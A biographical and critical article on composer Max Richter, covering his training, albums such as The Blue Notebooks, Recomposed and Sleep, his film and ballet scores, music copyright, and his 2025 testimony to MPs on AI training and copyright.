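# Max Richter: his career as a composer and his part in the debate on AI and copyright

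## Training and early work, to The Blue Notebooks (1966–2004)

Max Richter is a German-born British composer and pianist who writes mainly for strings and piano, combined with electronic sound. Much of his income depends on copyright, since record companies, broadcasters and film-makers need permission to use his music. This is one reason two House of Commons committees questioned him in February 2025, when they were examining whether AI companies should need permission too.

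### Childhood and training

Richter was born in Hamelin, West Germany, in 1966, came to Britain when he was about three, and grew up in Bedford. His parents were not musicians, but they played records at home, and he had piano lessons. In *Max Richter*, a Big Issue interview from around 2017, he recalled hearing Bach at four or five and noticing with some shock that the notes had a kind of grammar.

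At 12 or 13, Richter heard the opening of "Autobahn", by the German electronic group Kraftwerk, on television. He told the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll, in *Max Richter on the Meaning of Classical Music Today*, that he wrote to the BBC to ask what it was, waited six weeks for an answer and took the bus into town to buy the record. A synthesiser then cost as much as a house, he told Tom Huizenga in *What's Composer Max Richter Listening To?*, so he bought kits and built his own in his bedroom with a soldering iron.

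At about the same age, the local milkman, an artist who delivered milk to pay the bills, became his second teacher. The milkman heard him practising Mozart, decided he ought to know newer music, and began leaving LPs on the doorstep with the eggs. Richter described the deliveries to the magazine FACT (2008) as "the latest slice of hardcore minimalism". They included Philip Glass's *Music with Changing Parts*, which British shops did not stock.

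He studied piano and composition at the University of Edinburgh and then at the Royal Academy of Music in London. The technical teaching was old-fashioned and covered harmony, historical styles, and Renaissance counterpoint (combining independent melodies). He said in XLR8R's *Q&A* (2019) that it had bored him but was now a huge advantage when a film needed music he could reshape quickly.

In new composition, the colleges admired modernists who had given up tonal music. Tonal music, which includes nearly all pop and most of the classical repertoire, arranges its notes around a home key and builds on three-note chords called triads. In serialism, the best-known alternative, a composer fixes an order for the notes and derives the piece from it, and later composers treated durations and loudness in the same way. Richter remembers that a student who used a triad had more or less broken the law,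 and that his teachers saw an interest in tonal music as stupidity. He told Sarah Kirkup (2020), in *Contemporary Composer*, that the words "complex" and "good" seemed interchangeable. According to his first-person account in Electronic Sound's *Max Richter ‘The Blue Notebooks’*, the Academy also treated academic and electronic music as "completely different things", which left no place there for half of his interests.

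This is one former student's view, given decades later. Richter names the modernists Boulez, Stockhausen and Xenakis among the composers who mattered most to him, but he complains that for a long time their way of writing was "the only game in town".

Richter then studied with the Italian composer Luciano Berio, a leading modernist who nonetheless let older music into his own. (Richter hears scraps of Brahms and Schubert in Berio's 1965 piano miniature *Wasserklavier*.) Richter brought him a nearly unplayable piano piece, of the kind that ambitious students wrote to prove themselves. Berio opened the score and laughed. In the version Richter gave Carroll, Berio also asked whether this was really how he wanted to spend his time, and what he thought music was for. Richter was upset, but he came to regard the lessons as "permission to be simpler". Berio seems to have rid him of the assumption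 that a serious piece had to be difficult, without giving him a new method.

The lessons almost certainly took place in Florence. Richter gave that location to both Huizenga and Carroll, and it also appears in the Royal Academy of Music's *Max Richter*, a profile of its former student. The biography from the Elbphilharmonie, a Hamburg concert hall, places the lessons in Rome, but it also lists the Royal College of Music instead of the Academy and dates the founding of his first ensemble three years too early.

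### Piano Circus and minimalism

That ensemble was Piano Circus. The Independent reported four years later that, in the summer of 1989, six piano students from Edinburgh University had borrowed half a dozen electronic keyboards and played Steve Reich's *Six Pianos* in an art gallery during the city's Festival Fringe. Richter said they did it for fun. Hundreds of people turned up, television cameras followed, and Decca offered a contract with its new Argo label. Gramophone's *Piano Circus* (1991) welcomed the resulting disc, which paired *Six Pianos* with Terry Riley's *In C*, as "a decent new recording" of a piece that was rarely performed in concert.

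Both works belong to minimalism, a style that American composers developed in the 1960s. A minimalist piece repeats short patterns at length, with a steady pulse and simple harmony, and changes them very gradually. In *Six Pianos*, several players repeat an eight-beat pattern while others build up a copy of it a note or two at a time, shifted slightly in time from the original. Once the copy is complete, the two versions interlock, and listeners hear melodies that no single player is playing. *In C* consists of 53 short phrases. Every player plays them in the same order but decides alone how many times to repeat each one, so no two performances are the same.

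Richter told Carroll he had learned from this that repetition lets listeners get to know a piece as it plays, so that a very small change can then affect them strongly. He compares a new melody over familiar chords to a character walking into a room that the audience knows well. But he hesitates to call himself a minimalist, because for him a pattern is "not a thing in itself". Critics usually call him a postminimalist. Postminimalism keeps minimalism's repetition and simple harmony but uses them more freely and expressively. In early Reich or Glass, the gradual process is largely the point of the piece, whereas a postminimalist will bend or drop the process for a tune or a climax.

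Richter stayed with Piano Circus for ten years, and the group commissioned and performed music by Reich, Glass, Arvo Pärt, Brian Eno and Julia Wolfe. He encouraged the group to use live sampling and made a concert version of Eno's *Discreet Music* with electronics. He told Paul Tingen (2005) that the audience response to this version was "incredible" in *Max Richter*, an interview from the months after *The Blue Notebooks* appeared.

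In that interview he credits the audiences with turning him back to tonal music. He had noticed that people loved Reich and Pärt, while much of the avant-garde seemed to him like a composer giving a lecture. Twelve years later, he told Huizenga that Berio had been the turning point. The dates do not settle which account is right, because the sources disagree about when he founded the group. The Bayerische Staatsoper's *Max Richter* says he founded it after returning from Italy, but he told Huizenga that he and his friends were still students at the time. The account he gave Carroll in 2024 is probably the most accurate because it is the least neat. He said that Berio's questions, the concerts with six pianos and the new tonal music arriving from the Baltic states all "piled up" on him at around the same time.

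### Future Sound of London and the two copyrights

In 1996 the Future Sound of London, a British electronic duo, brought in Richter as a pianist for their album *Dead Cities*. He ended up co-writing a track, which they named "Max", according to *Max Richter (alumni)*, a biography from his former label, FatCat. On their later album *The Isness* (2002), he played, programmed, arranged, mixed, co-produced and co-wrote. He told FACT that he learned a great deal from people who began with the machines and had no interest in musical theory.

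Playing on a track and writing it are also legally distinct. A recorded track has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the music as it could be written down, and belongs at first to the writer, or to all the writers jointly. The other covers the recording, a single performance fixed on tape or disk. In Britain, the recording right belongs to whoever arranged for the recording to be made, usually a record company or an artist who paid for the session.

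A pianist whom a band hires for a session normally takes a fee and owns neither the copyright in the recording nor the copyright in the composition. If a radio station later plays the track, British law entitles the pianist to a share of what the station pays for the recording, though this does not apply to on-demand streaming. If the band has signed to a label, it receives a royalty under its contract. The writers of the composition earn a separate payment whenever somebody broadcasts the track, streams it, performs it on stage or presses it on disc. Collecting societies pass this money on to the writers and their publishers in whatever shares the writers have agreed. These payments can continue until seventy years after the last surviving writer dies.

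Which of the two rights applies also depends on how the music is used. Another group that recorded its own version of "Max" would owe money to the people who wrote it, but not to the owner of the 1996 recording. A film-maker who wanted to use the 1996 recording would need permission from both the writers and the recording's owner. So a musician who goes from hired pianist to co-writer, as Richter did on *Dead Cities*, moves from work that mostly pays once to work that can keep paying for life.

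### Memoryhouse

By the end of the 1990s he was earning money from commercials, television and film while putting most of his effort into his own music. *Memoryhouse*, his first solo album, came out in 2002 on Late Junction, a short-lived BBC label. It uses the BBC Philharmonic, a soprano, solo strings and piano, along with electronics and recorded sounds. Its 18 short tracks deal with twentieth-century European history, and several are about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In "Sarajevo" the soprano sings without words over swirling strings. Other parts of the album include readings from the Russian poet Marina Tsvetaeva and the recorded voice of John Cage. For the last track Richter fed a string section of sixty through a distortion pedal, the Electro-Harmonix Hot Tubes, to roughen the sound.

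Richter told Electronic Sound that *Memoryhouse* had no advertising, reviews or performances when it came out in 2002, and that within a year or so the BBC had closed the label and deleted the record. Later biographies say that the BBC called the album a masterpiece, and XLR8R suggests that this praise launched his career, but the evidence favours Richter's account. The BBC review that Kirkup quotes compares *Memoryhouse* with the American band Beirut, whose first album appeared in 2006, so the review cannot date from 2002. It fits the 2009 reissue by the independent label FatCat. The Independent and Pitchfork have both since described the album as a landmark.

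### The Blue Notebooks

After losing his label, Richter assumed that nobody was listening and decided to make his next record, *The Blue Notebooks*, as personal as he could. FatCat took him on. He recalled in 2018 that the label would have preferred the album without its spoken texts but gave way when he refused to cut them. The album had hardly any budget. He scored it for string quintet, piano and electronics, and the players recorded all the strings in one three-hour session on two-inch analogue tape.

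The actor Tilda Swinton reads the texts, for what Richter calls a token fee. They come from Franz Kafka's *Blue Octavo Notebooks*, the source of the album's title, and from the Polish poet Czesław Miłosz. In the opening passage, which *Patrick Pittman on Max Richter* quotes at length, Kafka says that everyone carries a room inside them, and that a person listening at night can hear a loosely fastened mirror rattling in it. Richter backed the voice with a typewriter, a ticking clock, a distant piano and a recording of his own window rattling in the wind, with so much added reverberation that it could be the sound of a beach or a railway line.

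He treated most of the electronics the same way. When some listeners told him the album did not sound very electronic, he answered that it was electronic, just not "shiny". For "Shadow Journal" he looped a viola playing broken chords and filtered out everything below 400 and above 1,500 hertz. The result is a soft wash of sound that most people would take for an old synthesiser.

"On the Nature of Daylight", the second track, has since become his best-known piece, largely through films. Richter took the album apart track by track for Sam Cleeve (2014), in *Max Richter on The Blue Notebooks*. He describes "Daylight" as strict Renaissance counterpoint for five strings and a deep electronic bass, with Purcell's fantasias and Beethoven's late quartets as its models. The key signature has six flats, so that most of the notes fall on the black keys of a piano, and he liked the idea of making something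 luminous out of the darkest possible material. (He told Cleeve that the bass came from a Minimoog synthesiser. In the interview with Tingen, held much nearer the time, he said that he played it on a software sampler with no samples loaded, which is the likelier story.)

In the first half of "On the Nature of Daylight", the strings repeat a slow sequence of chords. A solo violin then enters high above them with the whole main melody of *Memoryhouse*, which a cello plays on that album in "Europe, After the Rain". Richter described this method to Carroll as a new figure walking into a familiar room, though here the figure was also familiar to the few people who had bought the first record. He said in 2018 that he had wanted to make the connection between the albums "very explicit". The closing track, "Written on the Sky", repeats the harmony of "Daylight" on piano alone.

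The album also borrows from other people's work. "Old Song" contains the piano part of a song from Robert Schumann's *Dichterliebe*, without the vocal line, and "Horizon Variations" uses a chord progression common in Bach. Schumann's copyright had long expired, and nobody can own such a common progression. But Miłosz was alive and his poems were in copyright, so Richter had to ask permission to use them. In 2008 he still sounded surprised that the poet had agreed.

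The approach of the Iraq War prompted Richter to make The Blue Notebooks. He joined the large London march against the war on 15 February 2003 and recorded the strings soon after, though his accounts differ on whether it was one week later or a few. Either way, the album responds more to the case for the war, and the weak evidence behind it, than to the fighting. He asked Cleeve, "Where are the musicians willing to stand up and be counted?" He calls "Shadow Journal" a protest song and has described "On the Nature of Daylight" the same way.

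Limelight's *max richter the blue notebooks* calls the record a personal meditation on power and politics but "far from a protest album". Richter's own emphasis has also changed. Kirkup reports that he called it "an anti-violence record" around the time of its release, but in his interview with Tingen he said he supposed the texts were about "reclaiming beauty" and did not mention Iraq. The dates support his account of his motive, but it is doubtful whether a listener could guess it, since the words that refer most directly to war are Miłosz's, about the Second World War. When Carroll raised much the same difficulty, Richter granted that it was one of the paradoxes of music.

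In January 2005, Tingen wrote that critics all over the world had already lavishly praised The Blue Notebooks, and in 2008 FACT called it a classic of "quiet music". The Guardian later chose it as one of the best classical works of the century. The album was slower to make money. Two days after Richter delivered the finished record, and well before its release, copies were all over the internet. "So now people were listening but no-one was paying," he told Cleeve. He performed the whole album at the Royal Albert Hall in 2014, and in 2018 he said he could compose for a living largely because of the album.

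## Recomposed, Sleep and the music for screen and stage

After *The Blue Notebooks*, Richter made three more solo albums for FatCat. One of them, *24 Postcards in Full Colour* (2008), is a set of miniatures written as ringtones, because he thought composers were ignoring "a billion little loudspeakers". He found a much bigger audience at Deutsche Grammophon, the German classical label, first by rewriting Vivaldi and then with an album that lasts all night.

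### Recomposed

Antonio Vivaldi published *The Four Seasons*, a set of four violin concertos, in 1725. Richter fell in love with it as a child. He explained in WMUK's *Max Richter recomposes Four Seasons* that he later found it harder to love because he kept hearing it in shopping centres and while on hold on the phone.

In Deutsche Grammophon's existing *Recomposed* series, electronic musicians remixed recordings from the label's archive. Richter wanted to change individual notes, which a finished recording does not allow, so he went back to the score and, as he puts it in WNYC's *Recomposed by Max Richter*, "literally wrote myself into" it. He recorded the new version in Berlin in March 2012 with the violinist Daniel Hope and the Konzerthaus orchestra.

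Richter says he discarded about 75 per cent of Vivaldi's music. He looped much of what remained and phased it, setting it against a delayed copy of itself, much as Reich does in *Six Pianos*. He also moved some parts to other instruments. He told uDiscover Music that Vivaldi's regular patterns gave him a natural link to postminimalism, but that at every point he had to work out "how much is Vivaldi and how much is me".

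The first movement of "Spring" shows the method. Vivaldi opens with a bright tune for the whole orchestra, the most famous in the piece, and brings it back between episodes that depict birds, streams and a thunderstorm. In the bird episode, three solo violins trade trills and quick repeated notes. Richter adds a short electronic prelude, "Spring 0", and cuts the tune, the streams and the storm. He keeps the bird calls and loops them among the violins so that they overlap. Underneath, the lower strings repeat a slow chord sequence of his own that would suit a pop song. Listeners who know the original will still recognise it within seconds.

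The 75 per cent is his own estimate for the whole work, and the proportion varies widely between movements. In the slow movement of "Winter", for example, he keeps Vivaldi's violin melody but replaces the plucked strings that depict falling rain with a still, icy accompaniment. According to WNYC, it shows the influence of the Icelandic band Sigur Rós. For "Summer", Richter wanted "heavy music for the orchestra", and he admits he may have had Led Zeppelin's drummer, John Bonham, in mind.

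The album topped the iTunes classical charts in Britain, Germany and the United States. Gramophone's *RICHTER The Four Seasons* criticised Richter for welding Vivaldi's patterns on to "tediously repeating" chord progressions. That description fits "Spring", except for the word "tediously". The French education authorities set the piece for the baccalauréat in 2019 and 2020. The Académie de Bordeaux's *Etude sur l'album Recomposed de Max Richter* (2019), written for schools, analyses Vivaldi's concertos and then introduces minimalism and electronic music as the background to Richter's version.

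Richter needed nobody's permission to rework Vivaldi, who died in 1741 and whose music had been free to use for as long as modern copyright had existed. The remixers in the series had worked from recordings that the label controlled, whereas Richter worked from the composition alone. British law gives him copyright in what he added but not in Vivaldi's notes, so another composer can loop the same bird calls. But the makers of *The Crown* needed permission to use an excerpt from *Recomposed* for Princess Margaret's courtship in 2017.

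### Sleep

*Sleep* (2015) runs for eight hours and 24 minutes, and Richter intends listeners to sleep through it. Its 31 pieces, averaging about sixteen minutes each, are all variations on four or five themes. He plays piano, organ and synthesisers, with five string players and the soprano Grace Davidson, who sings without words.

In Big Issue's *Hamnet composer Max Richter reveals his music's secret ingredient*, from early 2026, Claire Jackson asked Richter about the simplicity of the music. He agreed that the melodic material was simple and said the piano part was "really just a chain of suspensions". In a suspension, the player holds one note of a chord while the harmony changes underneath. The held note clashes with the new harmony, and the clash eases when the note moves down a step. In a chain, each release leads straight into the next clash, so the music always seems about to settle.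 At the speed of *Sleep*, this can go on for a quarter of an hour without much of a tune.

The American neuroscientist David Eagleman advised Richter on what the brain does during sleep. They had worked together before on Richter's chamber opera *Sum* (2012), which uses Eagleman's stories about the afterlife. Deutsche Grammophon now describes *Sleep* as a collaboration with Eagleman. His advice may have shaped the piece, but it isn't evidence that the album helps people sleep better.

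BBC Radio 3 broadcast a complete live performance of *Sleep* from midnight to 8 a.m. on 27 September 2015, its longest live broadcast of a single composition. Richter and his players have since performed the work overnight in several countries, usually to an audience in beds. In July 2018 they played in a Los Angeles park with 560 beds and timed the last movement for dawn. They played to 400 beds in Antwerp's cathedral that September, and in Helsinki half the audience lay in two-person tents. In Universal Music Canada's *Max Richter Announces SLEEP 10th Anniversary* (2025), Richter says these concerts feel like "a community of strangers".

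He also calls *Sleep* protest music against a "super-industrialised, intense, mechanised way of living". In *from SLEEP (Deutsche Grammophon LP)*, Boosey & Hawkes' notes to a one-hour version, he describes it as a "personal lullaby for a frenetic world" and a manifesto for living more slowly. *The Blue Notebooks* had texts that pointed towards war, but the protest in *Sleep* lies in its length, because nobody can fit the piece into a working day.

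*Sleep* has still done extremely well on streaming services. In August 2025 Deutsche Grammophon announced in *New Album Sleep Circle Is Out On 5 September for 10th Anniversary* (2025) that it was the first classical record to pass 2 billion streams across all platforms. The label put Richter's whole catalogue at more than 3.5 billion, so *Sleep* accounts for over half. These are the record company's own figures, from an announcement meant to sell a new album. They also count plays rather than listeners, so one person who leaves the album running all night adds at least 31.

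The new album, *Sleep Circle*, reduces the material to 90 minutes, about the length of one cycle of human sleep. Richter chose its 24 tracks after performing a shortened *Sleep* on stage. Its release in September 2025 coincided with two overnight performances of the full work at Alexandra Palace in London, the largest so far. Grains Music's *Max Richter 10 years of Sleep* also mentions a 2020 documentary and an app from the same year that lets users assemble their own sessions for sleeping, meditating or concentrating.

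### Commissioned scores and licensed tracks

Richter has composed 60 scores, according to *A Conversation with Hamnet Composer Max Richter* (2025), an interview from BMI, an American society that collects composers' royalties. His score for *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), Ari Folman's animated documentary about the 1982 Lebanon War, made his name in cinema and won him the European Film Award for best composer. He later wrote for the television series *The Leftovers*, *Taboo* and *My Brilliant Friend*, and for the films *Ad Astra* and *Hamnet*.

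For this kind of work, a producer hires the composer for a fee to write new music that fits the pictures. The producer usually takes the copyright in the score and its recording, while the composer keeps a share of the royalties paid when broadcasters show the film.

Many people know Richter's music from films he did not score. A director who wants to use an existing track needs a synchronisation licence, which is permission, usually paid for, to set music to moving pictures. The production needs permission from both the composer's publisher, which licenses the composition, and the record company, which licenses the recording. Lawyers often use "synchronisation licence" only for the first and call the second a master licence. The parties agree which scene will use the music, how many seconds it will play, which countries the licence covers, how long the licence lasts, and whether the trailer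 may also use the music.

The law sets no price for such a licence, and either owner can refuse. Richter joined the debate over AI training in 2024, and much of it is about whether owners should also be able to refuse that use.

Films have long used "On the Nature of Daylight". Briefly's *'On the Nature of Daylight' Isn't Just a Needle Drop in Hamnet* traces this use back to *Stranger than Fiction* (2006) and notes that directors tend to choose the piece when a character has lost a spouse or a child. (A needle drop is the use of an existing recording in a film.) For Martin Scorsese's *Shutter Island* (2010), the music supervisor Robbie Robertson laid Dinah Washington's vocals from "This Bitter Earth" over Richter's strings. The result combines two compositions and two recordings, so it involves four sets of rights.

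Denis Villeneuve opened and closed *Arrival* (2016) with "Daylight". The rest of the music was a commissioned score by the Icelandic composer Jóhann Jóhannsson. The Academy ruled that score ineligible for an Oscar because, it said, voters could not easily separate its effect from that of the borrowed music. Richter's label, Deutsche Grammophon, credits him with "film scores for Denis Villeneuve, Martin Scorsese and Ari Folman", but only Folman commissioned a score from him.

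Richter composed the score for *Hamnet* (2025), Chloé Zhao's film about William Shakespeare and his wife Agnes through the death of their son. He told Apple Music Classical, in *Max Richter: Hamnet Live*, that he had used the instruments and musical grammar of Elizabethan England in ways that came from the characters' psychology. He told A Rabbit's Foot that he left much of the film without music because Jessie Buckley's performance as Agnes did not need it to bring out the emotion. For the finale, however, Zhao used Richter's "On the Nature of Daylight", by then 21 years old. The Ankler's *He's the Reason 'Hamnet' Makes You Cry Your Eyes Out* called that scene the most heartbreaking of the year.

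The score brought Richter his first Oscar nomination. The Royal Academy of Music listed the other nominees as Jerskin Fendrix, Alexandre Desplat, Jonny Greenwood and Ludwig Göransson, and Stereogum reported in March 2026 that Göransson had won for *Sinners*. The award is for music written for the film, so "Daylight" should not have counted, though nobody can know whether it influenced voters. That winter Richter also became a CBE in the New Year Honours, and in February the Berlin film festival gave him its Berlinale Camera. Zhao said at the ceremony, according to Reuters, that his music had a "really magical ability to pull me back into my body".

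### Is the music empty?

The critic Tom Service, who presents programmes on BBC Radio 3, was unmoved by *Hamnet*. He wrote in the Guardian in early 2026 that "the stunning thing about Richter's music is how empty it is". The article's headline singled out the use of an existing piece of music in the film's finale.

Jackson answered him in Big Issue. She conceded that popularity is rarely a good defence, but pointed out that film-makers had found "Daylight" suitable for everything from *The Handmaid's Tale* to *Hamnet*. This does not help her much, because a piece that fits so many different stories may contain little that belongs to any one of them, which is close to what Service was saying. Her better argument is that the harmonies in *Sleep* and *Hamnet* build towards a slow reveal, making the whole far more than the simple parts Richter describes.

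Splice Today's *Hack Spotting* instead blames the directors. It calls *The Blue Notebooks* masterful and devastating, but objects that Zhao and others use contemporary classical music without its context. The objection has some merit, because a cinema audience doesn't hear Kafka's words, which come just before "Daylight" on the album, or learn that the album was made in response to a war.

Richter would probably accept part of this criticism. The Line of Best Fit's *Max Richter always beginning* describes the musical language he was drawn to as "both full and empty", and in *Max Richter CBE* he talked to Fiddy about writing music that leaves the audience room. He told A Rabbit's Foot that scoring serious films is "about what you don't do". He and Service seem to be describing the same quality and disagreeing about its worth. The counterpoint in "Daylight" is good evidence that Richter has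 technique, but it doesn't show whether a listener ought to be moved, and Kirkup bases her case for him largely on how the music makes people feel.

### The ballets and While The Flood Rages

Critics have made a related complaint about his music for dance. Most of this music comes from a long partnership with the British choreographer Wayne McGregor, which began at the Royal Ballet in 2008 with *Infra*. Richter's 25-minute score was a meditation on the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system. He told Michigan Public (2020) that it is also about travel, and it draws on *Winterreise*, Schubert's song cycle about a lonely winter journey. He expanded the score into an album in 2010.

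*Woolf Works* (2015), their first full-length ballet, has three acts, each based on a novel by Virginia Woolf. Some critics found the score too cinematic and too emotional for the stage. Limelight's *Three Worlds Music from Woolf Works* argued that the same qualities were a strength on the shorter 2017 album, which opens with a 1937 recording of Woolf's voice. The Royal Ballet has kept the work in its repertory and revived it again in early 2026. Choreographers have also used *Recomposed*. McGregor set *Kairos* to it in Zurich in 2014, and Crystal Pite set *The Seasons' Canon* to it in Paris in 2016.

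*MaddAddam*, Richter's third major collaboration with McGregor, is based on Margaret Atwood's trilogy about a world wrecked by corporate greed, ecological collapse and a man-made plague. The pandemic delayed its premiere until 2022. Richter then reworked the music as *While The Flood Rages*, which Decca released on 16 October 2026. In The Line of Best Fit's *Max Richter announces new album in collaboration with Wayne McGregor*, he says he "took the material apart" to make something that works through listening alone. The Spanish magazine Rockdelux, in *Max Richter* (2026), also treats the album as a separate work and quotes him as saying that the ballet and the album each contain music missing from the other.

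He recorded it at Studio Richter Mahr, which he founded in 2022 with the visual artist Yulia Mahr, his partner and regular collaborator, on a disused alpaca farm in Oxfordshire. The studio has a room large enough for an orchestra and supports young artists with residencies, commissions and free working space. Mahr has said that she and Richter took a very long time to earn any money from their own work, and that artists need somebody to open doors for them.

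*While The Flood Rages* is much harsher than Richter's 2024 solo album *In a Landscape*, which returned to the style of *The Blue Notebooks*. The Irish Times' *Max Richter in a Landscape strikes a pleasing equilibrium* (2024) liked the balance on *In a Landscape* between music to admire and music to enjoy. Rockdelux warns that anyone who knows only *The Blue Notebooks* or *Sleep* will find *While The Flood Rages* surprisingly unfriendly. Industrial noise nearly drowns out the piano in "The City Was A Chaos", and "Data Ballistics" is a heavy stomp that represents the corporation in Atwood's story.

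Some of the material is familiar, however. According to JOLT's *Max Richter lets the flood in, then finds a choir* (2026), "Wave After Wave" darkens the theme of "Europe, After the Rain", the *Memoryhouse* melody that also returns in "On the Nature of Daylight". The reviewer also hears the piano of "Daylight" in the track "Quiet", but "Daylight" has no piano. The reviewer is probably thinking of "Written on the Sky", which repeats its chords.

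JOLT gave the album four out of five and ranked it among his best, partly because so much of it is ugly. Its main objection was that the short introductions and codas, which set scenes for dancers the listener can't see, make the first half disjointed. The last track, "Now We Can Sing", runs for more than eleven minutes and brings back the themes of two earlier tracks as the electronics give way to the full orchestra.

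## How he came to speak on AI, and what he asked for (2024–2025)

Richter seems to have started speaking publicly about AI in the autumn of 2024, when he was 58 and promoting a new album, *In a Landscape*. The subject does not come up in his long interviews with Fiddy in 2022 or with Carroll in September 2024, days before the album appeared. When he described electronics to Carroll as "the palette getting bigger", he meant synthesisers and computers that he operates himself. Five months after that interview, he told MPs that AI companies should not train on anybody's music without asking.

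### The Times interview and the October statement

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or music after learning patterns from existing examples, called training data. A developer has to copy this data before a model can learn from it. The dispute starts with that copying, because copyright is basically a right to stop others from making copies.

Richter talked to The Times about AI-generated music that autumn. Vincent (2024) summarised the interview in *AI Music*, written for the classical music site Ludwig Van on 4 November. Vincent reports that Richter believes AI-generated music is probably already in the charts without listeners knowing, that it has probably got into electronic music, and that current systems violate artists' rights. The wording is mostly Vincent's, in a jokey list with headings such as "The tech giants' land grab", and Richter may well have been more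 careful.

The only passage that Vincent clearly quotes from Richter is about something else. "What I put on the manuscript is what I can control," Richter said. "Everything else I can't control." He had told Fiddy much the same when she asked how he coped with social media. His work was what he could do with some notes on a piece of paper, and that was "the totality of my zone of interest". Although this is an odd outlook for someone about to lobby Parliament, a composer who wants to stay in his studio depends on copyright more than most, because it is how he gets paid for his music after it is released.

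He was also among the first to sign a public statement on AI training, released on 22 October 2024. Happening Media's *Statement Against the Unlicensed Use of Works in AI Training* names Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer and former AI executive, as the organiser. The one-sentence statement describes the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of their makers that "must not be permitted".

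Thom Yorke, Julianne Moore and Kazuo Ishiguro signed too. IFPI (2024), which represents record companies worldwide, reported 10,500 initial signatories. A day later, Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement calling unlicensed AI training "major, unjust threat to livelihood"* (2024) put the total at over 15,000, more than 1,000 of them from music. BPI (2024), the British record companies' association, gives over 32,000 in an announcement that has the same date as IFPI's, so BPI presumably updated the figure later.

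The sentence could win agreement from so many people partly because it leaves a lot open. It rules out only unlicensed training, and it doesn't settle who should grant the licence. The composition and the recording carry separate rights, so a composer and a record company could both sign and then argue about how to divide the fee.

### The government's consultation

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI, which ran until 25 February 2025. British law already had a text and data mining exception, which let people copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. Ministers were considering a much wider exception that would include commercial AI. According to Mixmag's *Composer Max Richter warns of no future for human creators*, they argued that the existing law caused "uncertainty" and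 held back investment.

The government set out four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it was.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright, so that developers would need a licence in every case.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception, so that developers could train on protected works without permission.
- **Option 3:** create an exception that does not apply where owners have reserved their rights, and require developers to be more open about what they train on.

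Ministers preferred option 3, usually known as the opt-out, but attached conditions to it. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of the hearing at which Richter appeared, the MP Chi Onwurah said the preferred option depended on suitable opt-out technology and greater transparency. Another MP, Paul Waugh, said the minister Chris Bryant had told his committee the week before that the government would drop the plan if nobody could find a technical solution. Many in the creative industries did not believe that ministers had an open mind. Complete Music Update's *Max Richter tells MPs that artists "must have the right to determine"* (2025) reported their complaint that, while the consultation was still running, the government had published a report that more or less committed it to the new exception.

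Owners can refuse under either an opt-out or an opt-in, but the two differ in what happens when an owner does nothing. Under option 3, the opt-out, developers may use the work of a composer who has never heard of the scheme, which an opt-in would not allow. A great many composers would probably do nothing in either case, so the default would determine whether developers could use most of the music.

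Opting out is also harder for music than for a newspaper. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask programs that collect web pages to stay away, but a composer's music is mostly on other people's websites. "On the Nature of Daylight" is on streaming services and in film clips, cover versions and fan-uploaded videos, and a notice on Richter's own site would protect none of them. The alternative is a registry. Owners would register a code computed from each audio file, and developers would check files against the registry before training on them. The government had not chosen a method, and the technology witnesses who testified ahead of Richter disagreed about whether such systems would work.

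### The hearing and the released statement

The hearing, on 4 February 2025, was a joint session of two select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs that examine government policy and take evidence. One covers culture, media and sport, and the other covers science, innovation and technology. UK Parliament's *AI and copyright* (2025) lists the hearing as a "non-inquiry session", meaning that it was not part of a formal inquiry. The committees had invited Google and OpenAI, but both declined because the consultation was still open.

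Richter was the only artist among the six witnesses. He sat on the second panel, with Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association and Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times, and answered eleven questions in a little under an hour.

He also released a personal statement that day, which the music trade newsletter Record of the Day printed in full as *Max Richter: AI Copyright Hearing Statement* (2025). It reads like a speech. Richter says he is happy to have the chance to address the committee, and then writes "Before I begin". But the UK Parliament transcript contains no such speech. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired his panel, asked each witness for "very brief reflections" on the earlier evidence and then moved to questions. Richter had probably prepared the text as opening remarks, which the session turned out not to include.

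Some press reports confused Richter's released statement with what he said to the committees. Mixmag presented the statement as a speech to MPs and members of the House of Lords, although both committees consist entirely of MPs. Complete Music Update also quoted it as what he had told them. LBC's *Human artists could disappear if copyright not protected from AI, MPs told* (2025) used his answers to the committees. Three of his most quotable lines appear only in the released statement: that the opt-out is "unfair and unworkable", that without fair reward "there is no future for human creators", and that people wondering who will headline Glastonbury may one day ask "what is Glastonbury?" He made an equally strong claim in person, saying that if copyright eroded there would be no artists in the future.

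The two documents also differ in what he asks for:

| Demand | Released statement | Oral evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before training | Yes, as the default | Yes, with no obligation to take part |
| Payment for the training itself | Yes | Implied, in a system that "valued the work properly" |
| Disclosure of what developers used | Not mentioned | Yes |
| A share of income from outputs | Yes | Yes |

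Anyone who knows only the statement will therefore miss his demand for disclosure, and the rest of his scheme depends on it.

### His argument

Richter's argument starts with the purpose of music. In the statement, he writes that a love song touches us because its writer has been in love, funeral music because its composer has grieved, and "a massive banger floods the dancefloor" because whoever made it knows joy. Music, he writes, gives "a direct glimpse into how it feels to be another person". He made the same case at the hearing when Waugh mentioned that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had studied the flute, and asked how Richter would appeal to him.

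Richter had already expressed this view in 2022, when he told Fiddy that composing was about communication, "engaging one-to-one with a listener". He told Carroll that somebody who connects with a piece shares something of its composer's consciousness, and he advised young composers to write from the part of their life story that nobody else has.

His best-known piece doesn't fit this view well. He told Cotonou, in *Max Richter on 'Hamnet'*, that "On the Nature of Daylight" is still an anti-war protest to him, whereas film audiences usually hear it as mourning for a spouse or child. He doesn't mind that people bring their own perspective, and he told Carroll that the listener supplies half of the conversation. If so, some of the feeling doesn't come from the composer, and a listener might supply it just as readily to a piece that no person wrote. It is easier to defend the more modest claim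 that many people value music partly because they believe somebody meant it, even when they are wrong about what that person meant.

Richter then argues that somebody has to pay for the time it takes to make music. He asks readers to think of the artist who first got them into music. Without copyright, he says, most of that artist's music would probably not exist, because the artist could not have spent the time making it. He adds that publishers, record companies, studios, venues and festivals also depend on copyright.

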